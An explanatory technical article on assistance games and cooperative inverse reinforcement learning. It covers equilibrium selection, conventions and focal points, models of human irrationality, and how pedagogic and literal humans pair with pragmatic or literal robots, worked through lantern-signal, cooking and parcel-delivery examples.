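# Human irrationality and conventions in assistance games

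## Assistance games, equilibria and conventions

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine assistant working together towards a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so they never compete. The assistant starts with a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one is, and it has to infer the actual goal from what the person does. Researchers have applied the model to software that helps people find files, to robots, and to building houses in the computer game Minecraft. Some now propose using it to train chat assistants.

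The model was developed in response to a problem with fixed objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so keeps dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The paper proposes that designers not specify the objective, and that the robot instead serve the person's objective, which it has to learn. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should aim for her to have coffee, not to have some itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already studied a closely related model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, and the term "assistance game" now covers both.

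A person and an assistant who share a goal still have to coordinate. There are usually many equally good ways for the two to act together, and people seldom follow any of them exactly. If the assistant works out one of these ways and interprets the person's actions as if she were following it too, it can become very sure of the wrong goal. How often this happens, how much harm it does, and whether better models of people prevent it depend on the case, but all three questions rest on a small amount of game theory.

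### The parts of the game

An assistance game can model a person clicking through folders to find a document and a program that can offer her shortcuts. Fern and colleagues tested their assistant on a task of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formal definition has the following parts, each shown with one possible choice for the folder example.

| Part | Meaning | In the folder example |
|---|---|---|
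| $S$ | States of the world, which both players see | The folder now open |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | Actions open to the person and to the assistant | Her clicks; the shortcuts it can offer, or none |
| $T$ | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | Which folder opens next |
| $\Theta$ | Possible goals; only the person sees the actual one, $\theta$ | The folder she is looking for |
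| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward, the same for both | Minus one for each click before she arrives |
| $P_0$ | The prior: how likely each starting state and goal is | How often she looks for each folder |
| $\gamma$ | A discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | A preference for arriving sooner |

The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn from $P_0$. Only the person observes the goal, but both the person and the assistant know $P_0$. At each step, they see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see each other's action. The world then moves to its next state.

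A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. The person's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot, so it depends on the whole history of play instead, because any earlier click may be a clue. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the joint expected return of a pair of policies as

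$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $T$ now stands for the number of steps. The expectation runs over goals as well as over luck. A pair that serves one goal brilliantly and the others badly will score badly unless that one goal is very common.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the policy that gives the highest return against a given partner policy. If the person always opens folders in alphabetical order, the assistant's best response is the policy with the highest $J$ given that behavior. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player could raise the return by changing only their own policy.

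In a game with one shared reward $J$, the best pair of policies is always an equilibrium. If it were not, one player could switch policies and increase $J$, so the new pair would be better than the best pair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives this argument and then shows that an equilibrium can be much worse than the best pair. Suppose two players each press button 0 or button 1. The shared reward is 10 if both press 1, 0 if both press 0, and −5 if they differ. Both pressing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to 1 alone lowers the reward from 0 to −5. This remains true if the reward for both pressing 1 rises from 10 to a million, so the players can be stuck pressing 0 even though they have no conflict of interest.

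Even if players were clever enough to avoid equilibria like that one and aim for an optimal equilibrium, one that no other pair of strategies beats, they would still have to agree on which optimal equilibrium to play. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One training run of a learning program may settle on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1". Both pairs of agents get a perfect score, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second would score 0, although neither has done anything wrong.

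Economists call this the equilibrium selection problem. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) focuses on its cooperative form, in which the equilibria are all optimal. In early work on assistance, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in a footnote that a coordination problem arises if there are several optimal pairs, and they left it to later research. They return to the problem in their conclusion, where they say that how two independent actors arrive at mutual best responses is an important topic for future study.

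Another reason to doubt that people will play an optimal equilibrium is that finding one can be very hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified game with one exchange per round: the person sees the goal and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. It proves that over many rounds no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have obtained, unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same. This is a worst-case result, and everyday tasks may be much easier. Still, it would be odd to build an assistant on the assumption that its user has solved a problem that no efficient algorithm is believed to solve in the worst case.

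### With the person's policy fixed, a one-player problem

In theory, we can avoid having to choose between equilibria by specifying how the person behaves, instead of treating her as a player who might do anything.

Fern and colleagues' definition treated the person's policy as a given part of the world from the start. The policy is a table of how likely she is to take each action in each state for each goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". Only the assistant then has decisions to make. It faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a one-player planning problem with part of the state hidden. The full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The assistant sees only $s$, but $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the episode and every action of the person gives evidence about it. Laidlaw and colleagues report that *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah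 and colleagues, 2020) stated the equivalence for assistance games in general, where finding a best response to a fixed human policy is the same problem as solving such a POMDP.

The evidence enters through Bayes' rule. Write $\hat\pi_H$ for the human model, meaning the assistant's assumption about how a person with a given goal acts. After seeing the person take action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant updates its belief $b$ about the goal to

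$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\hat\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta).$$

The assistant also uses $\hat\pi_H$ when it plans ahead, to predict what the person will do next under each goal she might have. An error in this human model, called misspecification, therefore distorts both what the assistant infers from her past actions and what it predicts she will do, and nothing else in the calculation can correct it. With the right $\hat\pi_H$, the assistant could help a drunk, forgetful or perverse person as well as anyone could, but with a wrong one it will do the wrong thing even if it makes no mistakes in its reasoning.

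Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a different reduction, which is easy to confuse with this one because it also ends in a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who instructs both players before the person learns the goal. The coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a complete plan, with an action for every possible $\theta$. Solving the coordinator's problem yields an optimal pair of policies, and the hidden state has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ values, far fewer than in cooperative games in general. But the coordinator chooses the person's policy for her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both actors that way. An assistant that solves the coordinator's problem and then plays its own half still relies on a human model, because it assumes that the person will play the other half.

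Fern and colleagues list the missing human policy as the first of two main obstacles to their approach, because designers deploy an assistant for many users whom it has never met. They begin by assuming that the user is close to rational and revise from there. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an observer cannot distinguish someone who pursues a goal perfectly from someone who pursues its opposite as badly as possible by behaviour alone, as Rohin Shah agreed in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020). A fixed human policy is also a simplification. Garrido-Merchán points out that the one-player reduction is exact while the partner's policy stays the same but fails when the partner is learning too, and people do learn how their software behaves.

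### Six lantern codes

A small example shows the problem with picking one good pair of strategies and interpreting the person's behavior through it. It is a famous one from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). A sexton in a church tower watches the British troops, who may stay in barracks, set out by land or set out by sea. He can hang no lantern, one or two. A rider across the river sees the lanterns and raises the matching alarm. The sexton is the person, since he knows what the troops are doing, and the rider is the assistant. Suppose that both score 1 if the rider raises the right alarm and 0 if not, that the three events are equally likely, and that hanging lanterns doesn't affect the score.

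The historical code was one lantern for land and two for sea. Swapping the numbers would have worked equally well, and so would hanging two lanterns for "they have not moved". Any code works if it gives each of the three events a different signal, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ perfect codes. This is the one-exchange game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, and their formula gives $3^3 \times 3^3 = 729$ joint policies, six of which are perfect. With $n$ goals and $n$ costless signals there are $n!$ perfect codes, so ten goals allow 3,628,800.

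Suppose the sexton and the rider each choose a perfect code at random, without talking. For any code the sexton chooses, one of the rider's six codes agrees with it on all three events, three agree on one event and swap the other two, and two agree on none. The rider therefore reads $(3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1$ event out of three correctly on average. With $n$ goals, the signal for any goal is equally likely to mean each of the $n$ goals in the other player's code, so the two succeed $1/n$ of the time. Although both codes are perfect, the rider does no better on average than by guessing without looking at the tower.

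Ignoring the tower is an equilibrium too. Suppose the rider always raises the alarm for a sea crossing, and the sexton hangs lanterns at random. The sexton cannot improve matters by signalling honestly, because the rider ignores the lanterns. The rider cannot gain by reading them, because they carry no information. The two succeed one time in three. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán works through the case with two states, where a code earns 1 and babbling earns 0.5, and concludes that when two programs train together and end up ignoring their communication channel, the training has converged to the wrong equilibrium and a better optimiser will not help.

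The codes no longer tie if hanging lanterns lowers the payoff. Suppose the troops stay put 60 per cent of the time, go by land 30 per cent and by sea 10 per cent, and each lantern subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. The best code uses no lanterns for the most common event, one for the next and two for the rarest, and earns 0.95 on average. The worst code reverses this order and earns 0.85. There is now a single optimal equilibrium, but all six codes are still equilibria, because a sexton who departs from the code to save a lantern loses a whole point when the rider misreads him. The lantern penalty selects a code only if both players work out which code is best and each trusts the other to have done the same.

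### Confidently wrong

On average, mismatched codes do no worse than guessing. What makes them dangerous is how sure the assistant becomes.

Reduce the game to two equally likely goals, A and B, and two signals. The assistant assumes a code in which signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B. It is modest enough to allow for mistakes, and assumes that the person sends the wrong signal 5 per cent of the time. The person in fact uses the reversed code. She wants A, so she sends signal 2. By Bayes' rule the odds of B against A, after $k$ such signals, are

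$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^k = 19^k.$$

The person is perfectly clear and consistent, but her consistency misleads the assistant, because each signal makes it more confident in the wrong goal. One signal raises its belief in that goal from 50 to 95 per cent, two raise it to 99.7 per cent, and three raise it to about 99.99 per cent, or odds of 6,859 to 1.

Requiring the assistant to be nearly certain before it acts would not prevent mistaken help. Suppose correct help is worth 1, wrong help is worth −99 and doing nothing is worth 0, so that the assistant should act only when its belief exceeds 99 per cent. Its belief already passes that threshold after the second signal. If the assistant assumes that people are noisier, its belief in B rises more slowly but still rises. At 30 per cent noise, it reaches 70 per cent after one signal, 93 per cent after three and 99.4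 per cent after six. The assistant also cannot tell from the signals that anything is wrong, because its model predicts a run of 2s from a person who wants B. It would need another kind of evidence, such as the person undoing what it has done.

### Conventions and focal points

People face problems like the sexton's all the time and mostly solve them, by driving on the same side as everyone else or by calling things by their usual names. Lewis's *Convention* analyses how they do this. On his account, a convention is a regularity in the behaviour of a group facing a recurrent coordination problem. Nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. Some other regularity would have worked as well. According to the 2026 paper *Convention for One*, Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy.

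The same paper argues that a single person can also have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate her present self with her past and future selves. If so, an assistant may encounter conventions that it couldn't learn from any amount of data about other people, such as one user's private system for naming files.

Philosophers mostly agree that conventions are, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "up to us", and that nothing in human nature or the outside world settles them. That explains why a convention holds once it exists, but not how two people coordinate without one. On this question, Lewis started from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how he had asked people to match a stranger's choice without communicating. Of 42 people he asked to name heads or tails, 36 said heads. Schelling called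 such a solution a focal point. People pick it because it stands out and because they expect it to stand out to the other person too.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) describes experiments in which a control group named whatever they liked, while another group tried to name the same thing as an unknown partner. Asked for a flower, 35 per cent of the control group and 67 per cent of those trying to match said "rose". Asked for a number, the control group favoured 7, at 11 per cent, whereas 40 per cent of those trying to match chose 1. So people trying to match look for the answer that a partner would look for, rather than just reporting their own favourites. This works far better than chance but still fails often. If 67 per cent say "rose", two strangers both say it only about 45 per cent of the time.

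Later experiments support this. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, it is now well established that labels guide people very effectively in games where every equilibrium pays the same. An assistant that reasons from payoffs alone has no grounds for choosing between heads and tails, because their payoffs are identical. It needs knowledge about people to recognize "heads" as the obvious answer.

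### How far people are from equilibrium

Equilibrium theory omits the fact that some options stand out, and also that people stop reasoning after a few steps. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Players who take no steps choose at random, and everyone else best-responds to a mixture of players who take fewer steps than they do. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted the data from many games. Under the distribution the model assumes, roughly 22 per cent of players then do not reason about the others, and another 33 per cent take a single step.

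A standard test is the game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0. In the model, a one-step player expects an average of 50 and says 33, and a two-step player says about 27. Both choices are reasonable, since 0 usually loses when real people play.

The third departure is noise. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey replaced exact best responses with choices that become more likely as their payoff rises, and let each player allow for the other's errors. They re-examined data from several games, including a card game in which, in equilibrium, both players show a joker 40 per cent of the time. One side showed it about 36 per cent of the time and the other about 43 per cent. These differences from equilibrium are small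 but in the directions that noisy response predicts.

The evidence comes mostly from short games between strangers for modest sums, and none of the games includes an assistant. It also does not point to a single replacement for equilibrium, because how people reason depends partly on the game. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) compared limited reasoning of the Camerer kind with "team reasoning", in which players ask what would be best for them jointly. People were readier to reason as a team when the jointly best outcome also paid the players more equally.

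Most work on assistance settles for a simple noisy model. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the return she can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect play. If one of two actions is better by 1 point, she picks it 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 3$, which is almost exactly the 5 per cent noise of the two-signal example. The formula is convenient and forgives slips. Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods for inferring goals from several interacting agents, warns that it is not enough by itself, because people also deviate in systematic ways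 that random noise does not describe.

A more important problem for assistance games is that the value $Q$ of a signal depends on how the person expects the assistant to interpret it. If she uses the reversed code and wants A, signal 2 has the higher value. An assistant that computes $Q$ from its own code will treat her correct choices as errors and find an implausible error rate of 100 per cent. Adjusting $\beta$ cannot correct this, except by setting it to zero, in which case the assistant learns nothing from her signals.

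### Three failures

The usual phrase "human irrationality" covers three different reasons why an assistant's prediction may not match a person's behaviour, and it helps to separate them.

When the person and the assistant follow different conventions, neither is irrational. Each plays half of a good pair of strategies, but the halves come from different pairs. The sexton who hangs two lanterns for a land attack is as competent as the one who hangs one. Because her actions follow a consistent code, they quickly mislead an assistant that assumes a different one, but an assistant that considered her code possible could use everything she did.

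A user departs from optimal play when her behavior falls short in a way that no change of convention would fix. She might click the wrong folder by accident, or forget that the assistant can offer shortcuts and take the long way every time. Accidents average out over a long enough record, at least if the assistant has assumed roughly the right amount of noise, but habits do not. An assistant that expects a nearly optimal user will see her repeatedly pass up the shortcut to her folder and conclude that she is looking for a different folder.

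A model of human behaviour that is accurate on average can still mislead an assistant when people differ. Suppose that 70 per cent of users follow the standard two-signal code, 30 per cent follow the reversed one, and none of them ever slips. A designer who pools their records will find that people wanting B send signal 2 in 70 per cent of cases, and may treat the other 30 per cent as noise. The average is correct, but no individual user behaves that way. When a new user sends signal 2 six times in a row, the assistant treats the signals as independent evidence and becomes 99.4 per cent confident that she wants B. But her code does not change between signals, so the last five add nothing to the first, and the assistant's confidence should stay at 70 per cent however many times she repeats the signal.

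## A cooking game in which waiting is a signal

In some assistance games, a person's best move is to do nothing for a turn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example in which a person and a robot cook together from meat, bread and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes one meat and two bread, or a soup, which takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes, but she cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both score 1 if they make the dish she wants and 0 otherwise.

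In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. The person makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait.

### Why doing nothing is informative

Malik and colleagues compare this solution with a literal human, who pursues her goal as if the robot were not there. She picks at random among the ingredients her dish needs, which are all three for soup, and meat and bread for a sandwich. Suppose the robot knows this and at first considers the two dishes equally likely. If she starts with a tomato, the robot can tell that she wants soup, but a literal human who wants soup does this only a third of the time. She starts with bread half the time when she wants a sandwich and a third of the time when she wants soup, so seeing bread raises the robot's belief in a sandwich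 only from 50 to 60 per cent. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, this approach failed up to half the time, while the optimal solution always produced the right dish.

Waiting works better because the robot knows the person would have made tomatoes if she had wanted soup. When she does nothing, it infers that she wants a sandwich. Likewise, the sexton's empty tower means "they have not moved" only because he would have hung a lantern if they had.

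Waiting can signal a different goal in another game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Salad needs spinach, and soup must not contain any. When she waits on her second turn, the robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. Waiting therefore means soup here, whereas it meant a sandwich in the other game. A literal robot that watches the same actions fails to work out what she wants.

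Fisac and colleagues call a person who chooses actions partly for what they reveal *pedagogic*, and a robot that interprets her actions on that assumption *pragmatic*. How useful a signal is to her depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when she would send it. They therefore look for a pair of behaviours that fit together, with the person choosing Boltzmann-rationally. In a game with four recipes and $\beta = 5$, such a pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for a literal human and a literal robot. At $\beta = 1$ the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so teaching hardly helps when the person acts almost at random. The comparison replaces both partners at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

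### Giving up a little to teach

The idea that people should sometimes sacrifice immediate reward to inform the robot goes back to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to prove that acting optimally in isolation can be suboptimal in the game. The person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any mix. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

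Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Considering only her own output, she should make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to think this way will infer from two staples that she probably prefers staples by a wide margin, and will make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own output but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

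Making one of each earns a total of $1 + 50 = 51$ whatever her preference, while making two staples earns $92(1 - \theta)$. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. If she were acting alone, she would do so only at exactly $\theta = 0.5$. The robot's responses remain optimal when she behaves this way, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if they lose some reward by doing so.

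### Three codes for the same kitchen

The paperclip example shows that teaching can be worthwhile, but not that there is only one way to teach. The ways to teach in the cooking game are easier to count if we simplify it further than Malik and colleagues do. Suppose there are two rounds, the two cooks move at the same time in each round, they must match the recipe exactly, and the robot always starts with meat.

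After the robot adds meat, three moves remain, her two and the robot's second. Soup still needs one bread and two tomatoes, which takes all three moves. A sandwich needs two bread, which leaves one move to spare. She can therefore open with tomato or bread if she wants soup, and with bread or a wait if she wants a sandwich. Three of the four combinations succeed every time. Opening with bread for both dishes fails, because the robot would have to respond to the same opening by adding a tomato for soup and by not adding one for a sandwich.

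| Code | First move for soup | First move for sandwich | Meaning of bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tomato | Wait | None, because it never occurs |
| 2 | Tomato | Bread | Sandwich |
| 3 | Bread | Wait | Soup |

Bread means opposite things in codes 2 and 3. If she follows code 2 and the robot follows code 3, she makes bread for her sandwich and the robot ruins it with a tomato. *NestRL* (2026), a paper on training AI teammates, calls each equilibrium of such a game a convention and argues that solving for one equilibrium is not enough when the human partner may follow another.

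Tomato and waiting, by contrast, mean the same thing in every code that uses them because of the recipes. Tomato means soup, since a tomato spoils a sandwich, and waiting means a sandwich, since soup needs both rounds. A robot could interpret both moves without knowing any convention, as long as it assumed the human wouldn't ruin her own meal. But with a third round and no penalty for finishing late, she could also wait when she wants soup and make bread when she wants a sandwich, so the meaning of waiting would depend on convention too.

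In the two-round game, the robot can also avoid interpreting the human's actions. If it makes bread on its second turn whatever she does, codes 1 and 2 both succeed. After adding a tomato, she adds the second tomato; after waiting, she adds the second bread; and after making bread, she stops. Only code 3 requires the robot to work out what she wants. The game therefore proves that incompatible solutions exist, but not that waiting is necessary.

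The cooks must also coordinate in the second round. If she wants soup and has made a tomato, one bread and one tomato are left, and either cook could make either one. If both make bread, the dish fails. Likewise, if she has made bread for a sandwich in code 2, one of them must make the last bread and the other must hold back. If each division of labour counts as a separate solution, code 1 has two, code 2 has four and code 3 has one, so the game has seven perfect solutions in total.

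### When she makes a move that the code leaves out

Suppose the robot has learned code 1 and the person makes bread. Under code 1, the probability of bread is zero whether she wants soup or a sandwich. Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's belief in each goal by zero, then divides by the sum of the two products, which is also zero, so the updated beliefs are undefined.

Game theorists meet this problem in signalling games, in which an informed player sends a message and another player responds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) requires, as is usual, that the receiver have a belief after every message, but Bayes' rule determines that belief only for messages that some type of sender actually sends. One way to fill the gap is to give unexpected messages small probabilities and apply Bayes' rule as those probabilities shrink toward zero, as *The Price of Anarchy in Markets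 for Lemons* (2026) does for a model of trade. The result depends on which small probabilities one assumes. If people who want soup make bread by accident twice as often as people who want a sandwich do, a robot that starts from even odds and sees bread should assign probability 2/3 to soup. If the accidents are equally common, the probability should stay at 1/2.

In the two-round kitchen, a Boltzmann-rational model supports two opposite answers, even though it gives every action some probability and calculates which mistakes are likelier. Suppose that her first move is noisy with $\beta = 5$, that she plays perfectly afterwards, and that both dishes are equally likely. Two robots both make bread after a tomato or a wait, and differ only in how they respond to bread.

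If the robot responds to bread with more bread, a person who wants a sandwich can safely start with bread, but a person who wants soup will fail if she does. Seeing bread therefore raises the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich to 98.7 per cent. If the robot responds to bread with a tomato instead, the argument reverses, and seeing bread raises its belief that she wants *soup* to 98.7 per cent. In both cases, the belief justifies the response that produced it. The two robots also succeed equally often on average, so neither the payoff nor the noise model gives a designer a reason to prefer one. Noise removes the division by zero, but the robot still needs to know what the person expects it to do.

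### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues' main contribution was a faster way to compute solutions. The earlier method had to consider every complete plan, or decision rule, that the imaginary coordinator could give the person. The number of rules is $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. With four moves (three ingredients and waiting), there are 16 rules for two recipes, 4,096 for six and more than a million for ten. The method also had to pair each rule with each of the robot's actions.

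The new method doesn't list the rules. It works backwards from the end of the game, as standard planning methods do, and considers one robot plan $\sigma$ at a time. A plan specifies the robot's action now and, for each move that the person might make, the plan $\sigma(a^H)$ that the robot will follow next. Since the person knows her goal $\theta$, the algorithm can calculate the value of each of her moves under that plan:

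$$Q_H(s, \theta, a^H; \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

It then assumes that she makes the best one:

$$V_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, \theta, a^H; \sigma).$$

This is the modified Bellman update. A Bellman update calculates a situation's value from the values of the situations that can follow it. Finally, the algorithm averages $V_\sigma$ over the robot's belief about her goal and selects the plan with the highest average.

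The algorithm can skip the rules without losing anything because, once the robot's plan is fixed, her best move for soup does not depend on what she would have done for a sandwich. It can therefore find the best move for each goal separately. With six recipes, it compares $6 \times 4 = 24$ values for each plan and state instead of 4,096 rules. The robot's inference is still built into the plan's responses, so a plan that responds badly to her signals gets a low average.

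The same step accommodates imperfect people. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average, weighted by the probability that she makes each move:

$$V_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H)\, Q_H(s, \theta, a^H; \sigma).$$

The probabilities may follow any rule that depends on the action values. Boltzmann rationality is one such rule, and another is to choose the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Fisac and colleagues' earlier method allowed only Boltzmann rationality. A person who always makes bread first out of habit does not follow such a rule, because her choice does not depend on its value.

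The problem of the reversed code also remains. The algorithm calculates $Q_H$ from the robot's own plan, so it can model a careless cook who understands the robot, but not a careful cook who expects a different robot. It also doesn't distinguish between codes that tie, because the maximum gives only the value of the best solution. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar observation about programs trained with copies of themselves: nothing in the objective identifies which of the equally good solutions the program has selected.

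One response is to drop the assumption that the person plays her half of an optimal pair. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, Shah and colleagues (2020) called that assumption unrealistic. They suggested starting from a belief about how people would respond to each policy the robot might adopt, and finding the best robot policy given that belief. This allows for people who misunderstand the robot, but someone still has to supply an accurate belief about how people would respond.

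With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster, taking 0.11 seconds compared with 395 for the old one. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients are harder for both methods because every robot plan needs a response to each additional move the person can make. With three ingredients, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

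These are still small problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), who propose a one-round shortcut for a special class of games in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe this kind of planning as still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. Laidlaw and colleagues have since worked with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, but by planning against a fixed human policy.

### Cooks who make mistakes

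To find out how much depends on a competent partner, Malik and colleagues simulated people and robots in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. Each simulated person was either pedagogic or literal, and either fully rational or Boltzmann-rational, which made four types. Each robot assumed its partner was one of these types and was paired with all four. The percentages below show how often the pair cooked the right dish.

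| Actual person | Robot assumes pedagogic, rational | Robot assumes pedagogic, noisy | Robot assumes literal, rational | Robot assumes literal, noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Literal, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Literal, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |

The person's behaviour matters much more than the robot's assumption. Three of the four robots averaged about 76 per cent across all the people, including the robot that assumed a literal, rational human. That robot did perfectly with a rational teacher even though it did not expect to be taught, so the signals in this game must have been clear without any special interpretation. The pragmatic robot for rational humans reached only 74 per cent with a literal, rational partner. This fits a later theoretical result in *Literal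 or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does better than a pragmatic robot with a literal human.

The exception is the robot that assumed a literal, noisy human. It won 48 per cent of its games with people who fit that description, more than any other robot did. But it lost a quarter of its games with a perfect teacher, because a robot that expects many mistakes will discount clear signals.

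Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Malik and colleagues report ranges of about ±0.45 around most of the success rates below 80 per cent. That is roughly the standard deviation of a single attempt that either succeeds or fails, so it measures how much results vary from game to game. The precision of the averages also depends on the number of games. The difference between 74 and 70 per cent in the third row, for example, may not be real. The gap between pedagogic and literal people is much larger and appears with nearly every robot.

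A follow-up with ten variants of human behaviour found the same pattern. Half of the variants had a preference for waiting, which Malik and colleagues modelled as a bonus of 0.25 for each wait. This bias matters because someone who likes waiting could send the signal for a sandwich by accident. Pedagogic people still did much better than literal ones.

These simulations test carelessness and bias, but not a clash of conventions. The pedagogic people follow policies that the solution method produced. None of them teaches according to a different solution, as the cook does when she follows code 2 while her robot follows code 3.

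### Twelve people in the kitchen

Real people might have brought such conventions to the game. In *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018), Rohin Shah welcomed the faster method because it made experiments with humans possible. Malik and colleagues included a first attempt at one. They recruited 12 people aged 18 to 25, ten of them men and ten with a technical background, to cook with virtual robots. Each person played four games with a robot trained to expect teaching and four with a literal one. Each game had two to five possible recipes and lasted two steps.

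Over all the games, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful ($p = 0.08$). It did significantly better with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Each person played each version once, so the five-recipe result is based on 12 games per robot. But ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, and nine found it easier to work with.

Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots. One said she had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", which is pedagogic behaviour. This is some evidence that people teach when they know a partner needs to learn. The main text calls the study "very preliminary", which is fairer than the appendix's claim that the evidence for the approach is strong.

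The experiment also made coordination easier than it would be in an ordinary kitchen. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that did not. At each step, the person saw the robot's move before choosing her own. She could therefore respond to its last ingredient, and the two never had to guess at the same moment who would make the bread. The study could not show whether people would teach a robot without being told that it expected this, or whether they would choose the signals that it had learned.

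## People teaching by demonstration, and robots that expect to be taught

A robot can go wrong by expecting lessons from someone who is just doing a task, or by missing the hints of someone who is trying to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that the person is just doing the task (a "literal" robot) or teaching (a "pedagogic" robot). They first proved a ranking of the possible pairings of person and robot. They then tested both robots on recordings of real people, and the literal robot did better than the theory predicted. They could explain only part of the difference between the theory and the results.

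### Grass or pavement

Suppose a woman wants a robot to deliver parcels across a park. Either she doesn't mind if it drives over the grass, or she wants it to keep to the pavement. The robot initially considers these equally likely. She demonstrates one trip where the routes over the grass and along the pavement are equally long.

A literal human who wants the robot off the grass takes the pavement, and one who doesn't mind picks a route at random. A literal robot that sees her take the pavement therefore raises its belief in "keep off the grass" from 1/2 to 2/3. A pedagogic human who doesn't mind always crosses the grass, because that route shows the robot that she doesn't mind. A pragmatic robot, which Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic robot, expects her to teach this way. If it sees her take the pavement, it becomes certain that she wants it off the grass, because she would have crossed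 the grass if she didn't mind.

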